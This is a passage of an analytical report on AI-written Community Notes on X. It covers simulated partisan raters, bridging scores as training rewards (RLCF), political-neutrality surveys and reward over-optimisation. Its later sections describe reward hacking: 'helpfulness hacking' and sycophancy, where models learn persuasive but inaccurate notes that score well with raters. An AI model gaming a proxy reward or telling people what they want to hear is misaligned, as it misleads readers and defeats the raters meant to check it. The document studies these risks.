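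*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found an anti-abortion slant in the contextual claims Grok generated, and traced it largely to one guideline in its instructions. Without that guideline, the slant was no longer statistically significant. An operator could therefore tilt many groups' statements at once with a small change that participants never see. A direct test would be to give similar groups equally popular statements that lean in different directions, then compare how far their opinions move.

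### Does the agreement last or lead to action?

There is the least evidence on this objection. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments stated their final positions immediately after the session, and the citizens' assembly discussed new questions each week, so the published results can't show whether anyone still held the new view a month later. No group had to carry out what it had endorsed. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call it an open empirical question whether people will accept and implement an agreement in the long term without the trust that face-to-face discussion can build.

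AI involvement may keep some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. They were judging the idea rather than a working system's output, so experience might change their minds.

The peacebuilding project came closest to action. The Alliance for Middle East Peace combined the five demands into a joint letter for its advocacy, but Konya and colleagues give no evidence that the letter influenced a government. In a stronger test, groups would use such a statement to make a binding decision, for example on a local budget, and researchers would survey the members again months later.

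## Can simulated partisan raters stand in for people?

Supernotes and the Habermas Machine both predict how people would rate each draft, because people can't rate them all. If X's Community Writer had written a hundred drafts for each of its roughly 40,000 submissions in June 2026, ten human ratings per draft would have totaled about 40 million, more than the 35.5 million in R Street's dataset, which covers the whole platform over seven months. Training a model on a bridging score would also take many ratings, because each new attempt has to be scored. Simulated raters could supply them cheaply, if their ratings match those of real people.

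### Trained predictors and prompted personas

Some simulated raters, including those in Supernotes and the Habermas Machine, are trained on real people's judgments. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to answer as a certain kind of person, or persona. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prompts a model to rate a chatbot's answer as a person of a given gender, race, age and level of education would.

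A trained predictor is least accurate where it has little data, such as on a new topic or for a rater with a short history. Its developers can measure this by testing it on real ratings held back from training. A persona needs no ratings and can respond to any topic, but its answers are based on the model's training text about the group and aren't fitted to how members actually rate notes. Most published tests concern personas, and most of those compare personas' answers with survey responses.

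### Do personas match survey answers?

Argyle and colleagues started this line of research with *Out of One, Many* (2022). Using data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they turned each respondent's race, age, party, ideology and other traits into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted for president. Its answer matched the real one for 85% of respondents in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020.

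Simulated votes matched actual votes 97% of the time for strong partisans, but in 2020 only 53% of the time for independents who leaned toward neither party, barely better than chance. The result for partisans is unsurprising, because the backstory included their party and party largely determines the vote. Party is much less useful for predicting whether someone will accept a note that a photo is old. The poor match for independents matters for bridging because the note intercept estimates how a politically neutral rater would respond.

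Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ran a harder test. They had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 surveys, 30 times each, and say how warmly it felt toward various groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall averages were close to the real ones, but three other results are bad news for simulated raters:

- The personas were too hostile. Simulated Democrats, for instance, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. The errors for partisan subgroups amounted to 10 to 20 points.
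- They were too uniform. The gap between partisans' feelings toward their own party and the other one had a standard deviation of 16.1 points in the simulation and 31.4 in the survey.
- They were unstable. When the researchers reran a simpler prompt three months later, the answers had changed. On the fitted line, a score of 0 in April corresponded to 19 in July.

The first two errors can push a bridging score in opposite directions. Exaggerated hostility makes a note look more divisive than it is, while too little variety among the simulated raters can make it look less divisive by hiding the doubters within each camp. Raising or lowering the approval cut-off can't correct both errors.

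*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons why such errors are likely. Training rewards a model for predicting the most probable text, which favours a group's typical answer over its range of answers. Text that names a group also often comes from outsiders, so a persona may reflect what others think of the group. For example, when asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

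Wang and colleagues compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. The models' answers were less varied than people's on every question. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, a hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Making GPT-4's output more random turned it into gibberish before it became as varied as people's answers. However, the study did not include political parties. The models were also less prone to imitate outsiders' views when they judged whether a message was toxic, which is closer to the task of rating a note.

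Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (October 2026), Kumagae and Kaneko tested whether simulated people gave realistic combinations of answers across a whole survey. Under the main settings, every language model did worse than a baseline that drew each answer from the real distribution without regard to the person's other answers. Measures that check one question at a time missed this failure. Bridging depends on these combinations because X's algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint from how that person rates many notes. Simulated raters could match the approval rate of every note and still give the algorithm wrong information about which raters disagree with each other.

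Models imitate people better when given more information about them. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), an earlier study gave models two-hour interviews with the people they were imitating. The models predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. But nobody has such interviews with X's raters, and conducting them would remove much of the cost advantage of simulation.

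### How a marginal note comes to look unanimous

Suppose 55% of left-leaning raters and 55% of right-leaning raters would approve note D. If each simulated rater always gives its group's most likely answer, they all approve, and a note with only narrow majority support appears to have unanimous support. The table adds two other notes, again with rater factors of −1 and +1 and no penalties.

| Note | Real approval, left and right | Simulated approval, left and right | Real intercept | Simulated intercept |
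|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 55%, 55% | 100%, 100% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| E | 90%, 90% | 100%, 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F | 90%, 45% | 100%, 0% | 0.675 | 0.50 |

The simulated raters can't distinguish D from E, although E is far better. They also rank D above F, although F has the higher real score. If a small change in wording raised F's approval on the right from 45% to 55%, its simulated intercept would rise from 0.50 to 1.00, but its real intercept would rise only from 0.675 to 0.725.

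Drawing answers at random, as Supernotes does, solves this only if the probabilities are right. If a persona has a 95% probability of approving note D, random draws will produce about 95% approval instead of 55%. A trained predictor has an advantage because training adjusts its probabilities to fit real ratings.

### Personas as fact-checkers and readers

Two studies come closer to the task of rating notes. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), Costabile, Orlando and colleagues gave 50 personas the demographic and political profiles of people in an earlier experiment. Ten personas judged each of 70 political and social statements after choosing a news article as evidence. They repeated this with three small models.

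The personas were good fact-checkers. Crowds based on Llama 3.1, the best of the three models, correctly sorted 67 of the 70 statements into true and false, compared with 62 for the human crowd. But the personas were poor stand-ins for a divided public because they agreed with each other much more than people did. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the personas scored between 0.85 and 0.93, while people scored 0.15. The personas' accuracy also did not differ significantly by party.

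This consistency is a defect for bridging, because personas that always agree can't be used to predict which notes would divide people. Costabile and colleagues see it as a possible strength because it makes the personas less biased, which is reasonable if the goal is to find out whether a claim is true. The prompt may be partly responsible for the consistency, because it asked the personas to contribute "thoughtfully and objectively", and few partisans rate notes on X that way.

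Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether simulated partisans respond to changes in wording as real ones do. They showed 176 American Republicans ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel. Each headline appeared either in its original form or with milder synonyms chosen by OpenAI's o3-mini, such as "criticism" for "attack". The researchers also gave o3-mini each participant's profile, including trust in the media and strength of conservative identity, and had it rate the same headlines. A second experiment included liberals and used rewrites that also changed the framing.

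The table gives the effect of the rewrites on conservatives, in points on seven-point scales.

| Judgment | Synonyms, people | Synonyms, simulated | Reframing, people | Reframing, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-conservative bias | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to the perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

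The synonyms had no significant effect on people, but they improved all four judgments among the simulated readers. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also wrongly predicted an improvement. With the deeper rewrites, the simulated conservatives shifted in the same direction as real conservatives, but three of the six models predicted that liberals would react badly, and real liberals did not.

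Simulated readers therefore seem more useful for comparing very different texts than for choosing among near-copies. That is a problem for best-of-n selection, where many drafts differ only in wording. A program that searched a hundred such drafts with these readers would probably choose the one with the softest words, and real opponents might not care. (Notes differ from opinion headlines, and a sourced correction may depend less on tone.)

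Feroz and Kunst also cite a replication by Cui, Li and Zhou of 156 psychology experiments, in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, which are effects that differ between groups or conditions. Predicting cross-group approval mostly means predicting interactions, such as whether a change that pleases one side will annoy the other.

### Why more personas don't cancel the error

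Averaging works well for people because their mistakes partly differ. One rater misreads a note, another dislikes its source, and with enough raters these quirks cancel out. Personas of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If each rater's error has a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, the average of n raters has an error of

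s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If s = 0.20 and the raters' errors are independent (ρ = 0), a hundred raters reduce the error to 0.02. When ρ = 0.8, the error falls only to about 0.18, whether there are a hundred raters or a million.

Costabile and colleagues' data show this effect. I estimate from their results by gender that individuals judged about 72% of the statements correctly and that pooling their answers raised this to 89%.

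Individual personas based on Gemma 2, another of the models, were right about 88% of the time, and pooling them raised this only to 89% because they mostly failed on the same statements. If ten such personas had made independent errors, the majority would have been right on more than 99% of the statements.

The bridging formula can't remove an error that all the personas share, just as it can't remove a false belief that people on both sides share. If every persona, left or right, overrates polished notes by 0.15, the whole error goes into the intercept.

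Using several models may help, but only if their errors differ. Feroz and Kunst's six models all overreacted to the synonyms, though all six came from one company. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a simple word-listing task, and even combinations of models produced less variety than people did.

### Should AI ratings count?

R Street proposes adding AI raters to Community Notes to relieve the shortage of human ratings. It estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours just marking AI notes as unnecessary. Several models, trained on past ratings from across the political spectrum, would each represent a different perspective. Their initial assessments would help people find promising notes sooner. R Street wants AI ratings to count less than human ones, to be labeled in the public data and to be checked regularly for bias.

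These would be trained predictors, so the failures of prompted personas don't automatically apply to them. But the proposal combines two roles with different risks. If AI raters only sort the queue, people still make every decision, but a note wrongly ranked low may never get enough human ratings to expose the mistake. Sending a random sample of low-ranked notes to people would reveal such errors. The Helpfulness Rejector in X's Community Writer already does something similar to sorting by discarding drafts before anyone sees them.

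If AI ratings also count toward a note's score, X would have to limit their combined weight, not just the weight of each one. If each counted for a tenth of a human rating, 200 AI ratings would equal 20 human ones, twice as many as a note effectively needs to become Helpful. AI raters might also make the same mistakes as AI writers. A model that takes a joke for a factual claim when it writes a note could easily do the same when it rates one.

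Li and colleagues think only people should rate notes. They argue that the public trusts Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who writes them, and they want X to do more to verify that each rating account belongs to a distinct person. In their proposal, AI would help raters check claims. For example, one model could look for misrepresented sources and counter-evidence while another defended the note, and the rater would judge the exchange. AI could also group near-identical notes so that people don't have to rate the same argument repeatedly.

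Li and colleagues present this as a research agenda and don't test it. They acknowledge that the assistants could make the same errors as AI writers. Assistance could also make human errors more alike, because a thousand raters who read the same flawed critique no longer judge independently. Assistance does little for notes that nobody rates, which is the problem R Street wants to solve.

The two sides partly agree. Li and colleagues accept simulated ratings for training a model to write notes, where people can still reject the result, and R Street wants human oversight of AI raters. They disagree about whether a predicted opinion should count as approval. The evidence so far favours keeping predicted opinions out of the score. Simulated raters can filter out poor drafts before people read them, but no published result shows that they can detect the disagreements the score is meant to measure.

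### What a validation test would need

A convincing test would compare simulated and real ratings of the same notes, on topics the predictor had not trained on. Randomly holding back some ratings would make the test too easy, because the predictor may have learned from other people's ratings of the same note or from similar notes. Researchers could instead remove every note about vaccines from the training data, for example, and test the predictor on those notes.

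The test should also include events from after the language model's training ended. X publishes its notes and ratings, so a model may have been trained on the outcomes it is meant to predict. New events also show whether a persona stays accurate as politics changes. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, and its estimate of the Republican vote share among survey respondents was off by 1.3 percentage points for 2012, 4.5 for 2016 and 6.0 for 2020.

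Researchers should report accuracy separately for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, and for smaller groups where possible, because a good average can hide large errors for some groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that, in Singapore, simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Researchers should also check whether simulated raters reproduce the spread of ratings within each group and how each person's ratings of different notes relate to one another.

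Researchers should compare the simulated raters with simple baselines to see whether the simulation adds anything, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also recommends. For every note, one baseline could predict each group's usual approval rate. Researchers should also repeat the test with reworded prompts and newer versions of the model, since Bisbee and colleagues found that both can change the answers.

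Researchers can also check simulated raters against known human results. The simulated raters should reproduce Li and Bakker's finding that the preference for AI notes weakens among right-leaning raters and disappears on posts about AI-generated content. They also shouldn't respond to changes that have no effect on people, such as the synonyms in Feroz and Kunst's headlines.

Most importantly, the test should measure how well the simulated raters choose between drafts for the same post, since that is what a search uses them for. Settling each pair with real ratings would be expensive, because reliably telling a draft with 55% approval from one with 60% takes about 1,500 ratings of each. But researchers can collect a few ratings on each of several hundred pairs and count how often people prefer the simulated raters' choice. De and colleagues did this on a small scale when they compared Supernotes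 with randomly chosen candidates. Testing prompted personas the same way would show whether they choose better or worse than a predictor trained on real ratings.

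## Can a bridging score serve as a training reward?

Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) would use the predicted scores as a reward to train the model, so that its first drafts get approval across groups more often. Picking the best of a hundred drafts leaves the model unchanged, so each new post needs another hundred. Li and colleagues proposed RLCF in June 2025 as part of a research agenda. They describe it in a few paragraphs and report no training run.

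### From predicted ratings to a reward

In RLCF, the language model writes a note on a post, and a reward model predicts how different types of raters would judge it, much as the network in Supernotes does. The system then calculates the note intercept that X's algorithm would infer from those predicted ratings and uses this expected intercept as the reward. Training makes notes with a high reward more likely.

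A reward model could also predict the final score directly, without first simulating individual raters. Li and colleagues prefer to simulate the raters but don't say why. Doing so makes every rating a training example, even on notes that never reached a status. It also lets developers change the mix of simulated raters without retraining the reward model.

Li and colleagues don't write out an objective. In the form usual for reinforcement learning from human feedback, it would be

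maximise: average of î(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a post, y is a note on it, and î is the predicted note intercept. π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the same model before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀ by averaging log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the notes that π writes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same penalty as a standard part of preference training. The penalty matters because the reward model is most reliable on text similar to the notes it was trained on.

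The best possible solution to this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(î(x, y) / β)

In the example with 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, notes A and B have intercepts of 0.60 and 0.65. If the starting model is equally likely to write either note, a β of 0.5 makes B only 1.1 times as likely as A, so training changes almost nothing. A β of 0.05 makes B 2.7 times as likely, and a β of 0.01 makes it 148 times as likely. Because intercepts vary so little, β has to be small for training to have much effect. But when β is small, an error of a few hundredths in the predicted intercept can determine which note the model learns to write.

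### The difference from ordinary preference training

Ordinary preference training usually shows raters two answers and asks which one they prefer. The reward model then learns a score r for each answer so that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

*PEBS* (2026) points out that the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, pools everyone's choices and drops the information about who made them. The resulting reward fits an average rater who may not resemble any real one, and training treats disagreement as noise.

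Suppose all 80 left-leaning raters prefer note A and all 20 right-leaning raters prefer note B. A wins 80% of the comparisons, so its score is higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and training pushes the model toward A. A bridging reward based on the same people's ratings pushes the model toward B.

RLCF changes how much each person's opinion counts, but it still reduces all the opinions to a single number, because the bridging reward is a kind of average. Without X's penalties, the reward gives each right-leaning rater in this pool four times the weight of each left-leaning one.

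A bridging score also requires several people to rate the same text and each person to rate several texts, with an identifier linking each person's ratings. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the preference datasets available to researchers typically contain the prompt, the answers, the choice and perhaps a timestamp. Community Notes has the missing information, and its ratings come from a large community, whereas preference training often relies on a small group of paid labellers.

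Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only on the predicted score would converge on safe, bland notes. They suggest also rewarding notes with a new style, framing or line of research.

### CN Grok, the closest case in use

Three of the people who proposed RLCF, Brad Miller, Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter, also wrote the paper on X's Community Writer. One of its two drafting models, CN Grok, comes close to their proposal. Miller and colleagues state that X trained a Grok model further on Community Notes data, using "inputs about what people previously found helpful", to improve its research, judgment and presentation. X also used Community Notes data to train the Helpfulness Rejector, the filter that predicts whether a note will become Helpful.

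X has disclosed little else about the training. Miller and colleagues don't specify the algorithm, the reward, the amount of data or the version of Grok they started from. They also don't say whether the training took raters' viewpoints into account, or whether the Helpfulness Rejector supplied the reward as well as filtering the drafts. For both models, they mention only published prompts.

Several different methods would fit this description. X could have trained CN Grok to imitate past Helpful notes, which involves no reward. It could also have used reinforcement learning with the predicted chance of Helpful status as the reward, or RLCF in full. CN Grok therefore shows that X finds the data useful for training a model to write notes, but it isn't evidence that RLCF works.

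A reward based on predicted status would also differ from the one Li and colleagues propose. Status is a yes-or-no outcome, so a note that just misses the threshold counts the same as a terrible one. Status also depends on how many people see the post, so a good note on a little-seen post usually ends up in the same category as a bad one. An expected intercept would preserve these differences if the reward model predicts individual ratings well.

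X could test whether the extra training helped by comparing drafts written for the same post. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer may submit drafts from both CN Grok and the general-purpose Grok 4.20. The comparison would leave out posts where only one model produced an acceptable draft, which may be where the training matters most. It also wouldn't separate the effect of the training from that of the models' different prompts. Miller and colleagues report results only for the Community Writer as a whole.

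### Why a general assistant is harder to train this way

*AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (Tang, 2025) proposes using bridging rewards well beyond fact-checking, in assistants adapted to a particular community's history, dialect and norms. RLCF would reward answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. The essay's main example is a deliberation in Taiwan in which 447 citizens discussed scam advertisements in groups of ten. The example supports consulting the public, but nobody trained an assistant on the results.

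Community Notes has a shared pool of raters, so people with different viewpoints often rate the same note. A chatbot's answer normally has one reader. If that person likes it, the developer still doesn't know whether someone with opposing views would. To use a bridging score as a reward, developers would have to show the same answers to many people, or rely on predicted ratings even more heavily than a note writer does.

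The relevant divide also changes with the topic. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked Americans for their positions on 20 political issues. The main divide in their answers was between liberals and conservatives, but positions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, were almost unrelated to it. A rater factor learned from one set of topics could therefore put people on the wrong side of the divide over another topic.

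Many requests involve no political divide. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, and viewpoint has no effect on ratings, the intercept is the average approval and bridging adds nothing. Bridging could even do harm, because the raters' main disagreement might be over whether answers should be short or long. A bridging reward would then favour answers of medium length, although the assistant could easily give each user the length they like.

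### Asking people which side they are on

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley, has proposed a target for political questions that avoids some of these problems. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he called it maximum equal approval. An answer should win as much approval as possible from each side of a debate, and the same amount from both.

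Stray and colleagues later defined this formally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The target is the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂. Without the frontier condition, an answer that both sides hated equally would also qualify.

To measure approval, the researchers took ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five AI models answered each question as they normally would. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. That produced 1,600 answers. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and judged one answer on each, without knowing which model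 had written it.

One survey question replaces the rating history that X needs to estimate a person's viewpoint, and the sides can differ by issue. Existing datasets lack the ratings this method needs. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, participants wrote their own prompts, so different people did not rate the same answer. The Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced for training models on diverse preferences, has no political prompts.

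The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve). The last column, calculated from the other two, is the intercept a bridging algorithm would give if the two sides had rater factors of −1 and +1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average of the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.670 |
| Gemini, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.655 |
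| GPT, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.660 |
| Grok, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.605 |
| Llama, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.610 |
| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.610 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |

The balanced answers did best on this average and came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. Approval of Grok's normal answers was nearly as even across the two sides but lower on both, and those answers reached the frontier on only 5% of issues. A bridging reward would therefore steer a model in a sensible direction, but the effect might be weak because the balanced answers beat Claude's normal ones by only 0.015.

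On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues describe this as high approval, but 0.50 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", so 0.60 is lukewarm. Results varied by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. The balanced answers gave each side one paragraph, so Stray and colleagues attribute the drop to conservatives' disapproval of including the other side at all.

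The choice of survey question also matters for a reward. Switching from an answer on the participant's own side to a balanced one lowered ratings by a little under 10% on "I approve of this AI response", but by at most 2% on "This AI response is fair". Training on approval would therefore reward a model more for telling people what they want to hear, if it could guess their politics from the prompt. Basing the reward on fairness, or always including both sides' ratings, would weaken that incentive.

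*Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) outlined how to get from such surveys to a trained model. Researchers would write many versions of an answer with different slants, survey both sides to find the version with maximum equal approval, and train a model to produce answers close to it, as judged by a numerical measure of textual similarity or another language model. They would then test the model on issues outside the training data. The 2026 study carried out the survey part but trained no model, so it is still unknown whether cross-group approval learned on one issue carries over to another.

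A training run would also need many more ratings. The study averaged about 19 participants per answer, which is enough to compare types of answer across ten prompts but not to choose between two similar answers to one prompt. Stray and colleagues suggest evaluating new answers automatically with simulated respondents that have been checked against the survey. That would reintroduce the weaknesses of simulated raters, especially their poor record on small changes of wording.

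### Reward models that distinguish between groups

A bridging reward depends on predicting each side's approval accurately, which is hardest for the smaller side. In the pool of 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, the right provides a fifth of the data but determines half of the reward. Recent work on group-aware reward models addresses this imbalance, though usually for cultural or demographic groups rather than political opponents.

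*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) trains a reward model to learn the traits that several groups all value, instead of training a separate model for each group, so a small group benefits from everyone's ratings. In experiments, it improved the win rate by up to 20% over an earlier method that trains separate models and optimises for the worst-off group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) balances the preferences of cultural communities during training. Across two datasets and seven countries, the minority's reward model improved by up to 7 points over the baseline.

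Both figures are best cases, and neither experiment used a bridging score as the reward. Still, the results suggest that developers can make the better predictions of a small group's preferences that RLCF would need without collecting much more data from that group.

*PEBS* corrects for differences in how individual raters use the scale, as the rater intercept does on X. It requires stable rater identifiers, so it would not work on a dataset without them.

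*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) distinguishes models that use information about the raters from models that predict a whole distribution of ratings. A bridging reward needs information about the raters, because a distribution doesn't show who approved. If half of all raters approve of an answer, the distribution is the same whether the split follows party lines or is unrelated to them, and a bridging reward has to distinguish these cases.

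Another approach uses no human raters during training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. For each topic, the judge receives a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer and places the new answer between them on a five-point scale. An answer at the midpoint gets the highest reward. The judge also scores helpfulness, and an unhelpful answer gets no reward however balanced it is, so the model can't get a reward by refusing to engage. The paper reports that the trained model treats the two sides substantially more consistently.

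This is the closest of these methods to a working bridging reward for an assistant, but it rewards balance as judged by a model, not approval by people who disagree. Stray and colleagues' results give some support for substituting balance for approval, since the two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by only 0.01 on average. Their abortion result shows that this substitution can fail on a particular issue.

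### Who may train on the data?

Li and colleagues call the public Community Notes data a "unique testbed" for new training methods, but X had banned much of that work less than four weeks before their paper appeared. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train large AI models*, dates the ban to 4 June 2025 and suggests that X wanted to keep the competitive value of its content for itself.

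X (2025) forbids developers, in its Developer Agreement, to use its interface or content to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". It defines content as posts, profile information and any other data that X makes available through the interface "or by any other means authorized by X". On a plain reading, that includes the notes and ratings that anyone can download. The agreement's list of definitions doesn't explain what counts as a foundation or frontier model. Still, the ban would probably cover fine-tuning a large open-weight model to write notes, which is the central step of RLCF.

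Outsiders seem to have more freedom with small models, because the clause doesn't clearly forbid training a small network to predict ratings, like the one in Supernotes, and using it to choose among drafts from an unmodified language model. They can therefore study the reward, but they would need X's permission to study what happens when a large model trains on it. European law doesn't obviously remove that requirement, because under the agreement, researchers who get access through the EU's Digital Services Act may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU.

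Coleman told Engadget that X might extend the written suggestions from Collaborative Notes to the AI note writer interface. Independent developers could then use the suggestions to revise their notes, but under the ban only X could use them to train a large model.

For now, X is the only organisation that clearly has both the data and the right to run RLCF on Community Notes, and it hasn't published enough about CN Grok for others to learn from the attempt. Researchers who want to train assistants on cross-group approval can use the dataset that Stray and colleagues released with their code. It contains 29,736 ratings of approval, compared with 35.5 million ratings in R Street's Community Notes data.

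## What goes wrong when a model is optimised for cross-group approval?

A model optimised for predicted cross-group approval can fail because the predictions are inaccurate or because people misjudge the text. Human ratings can expose inaccurate predictions, but not mistakes that the raters share. Optimisation makes both problems worse, because searching for high scores also finds texts whose scores are too high. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure levels off or declines.

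### How choosing the best draft inflates its score

Suppose a system writes several drafts of a note, and real raters would give each one a note intercept of 0.30. A model predicts these intercepts correctly on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The system keeps the draft with the highest prediction, which is the one with the most favourable error. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above it. The chosen draft therefore has a predicted intercept of about 0.39 with 16 drafts and about 0.43 with 100, although raters would still give it 0.30. With 100 drafts, there is a 90% chance that at least one prediction exceeds 0.40, X's cut-off for Helpful status.

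Real drafts differ in quality, so part of the predicted gain is usually genuine. If the true scores have standard deviation τ and the errors have standard deviation s, the genuine fraction of the gain is τ² / (τ² + s²). In the table, s is 0.05 throughout.

| Spread of true scores (τ) | Best of 16, predicted | Best of 16, actual | Best of 100, predicted | Best of 100, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
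| 0 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

A set of near-identical drafts from one language model probably resembles the middle row, where going from 16 to 100 drafts adds 0.04 to the predicted score and less than 0.01 to the actual score.

Selection does no harm in these examples because the predictor's errors are random. Systematic errors would make it harmful. For instance, if the predictor overrates confident wording and real raters dislike too much of it, searching through more drafts will produce increasingly confident ones, and the actual score will fall.

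### What later human ratings can correct

On X, people rate the chosen draft themselves. Their ratings don't depend on the predictor's overestimate, so the score should be near 0.30 and the note should stay unpublished. The mistake wastes some raters' time, and the system may have discarded a better draft because of it.

This correction is less reliable when a note has few ratings, because human scores also depend partly on luck. In Li and Bakker's data, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.30 around the values their model predicted. The average of ten such ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a note with a true score of 0.30 has roughly a 15% chance of reaching 0.40. With fifty ratings, the chance is about 1%. X's penalties and extra filters make the 15% figure lower in practice, but a bot that submits thousands of mediocre notes will still get some published.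 Because X keeps recalculating the scores, this kind of luck may explain some of the 30% of displayed notes that later disappear.

Training a chatbot on predicted approval builds the predictor's errors into the model. Human ratings don't correct these errors, because the chatbot sends its answers straight to users without anyone rating them first. Raters also cannot correct errors that they would make themselves.

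### Research on over-optimisation

The classic experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then declined as the square root of the KL divergence increased. KL divergence is the same measure of drift that the usual RLCF objective penalises. The curve changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could predict the peak gold score.

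Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how that limit depends on the amount of rating data. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M. Beyond that point the data can't support further gains, and real quality may start to fall.

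To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score followed the formula closely, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. The formula's logarithm implies steeply diminishing returns, with 500 times as much data raising the attainable gain by only about 40%.

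Only comparisons relevant to the prompt count toward the limit. For best-of-n selection, K is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 3.6 for 100. If one in 10,000 of 300,000 comparisons is relevant to a new topic, only 30 count, and log 30 is 3.4, so choosing the best of 100 drafts would already be at about the limit. This is a rough extrapolation from an idealised model, but it suggests that a bridging score is easiest to over-optimise on new topics and for groups with few ratings.

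In both experiments, the gold standard was an AI model that scored quality on a single scale. The experiments show how a proxy diverges from its target, but not how soon predicted cross-group approval would diverge from actual cross-group approval. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Persuasive but inaccurate text

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which models learn to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but aren't accurate. They cite research on sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They expect the problem to grow as models get better at assembling plausible evidence for almost any claim.

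For example, suppose a polished note makes a claim that its source doesn't support. On each side, 80% of raters would approve the note if they missed the problem, but one rater in ten notices it and rejects the note, so approval is 0.72 on both sides. An accurate but clumsy note gets 0.65 on both sides and ranks lower. Bridging doesn't change this ranking, because raters on both sides are equally likely to miss the problem.

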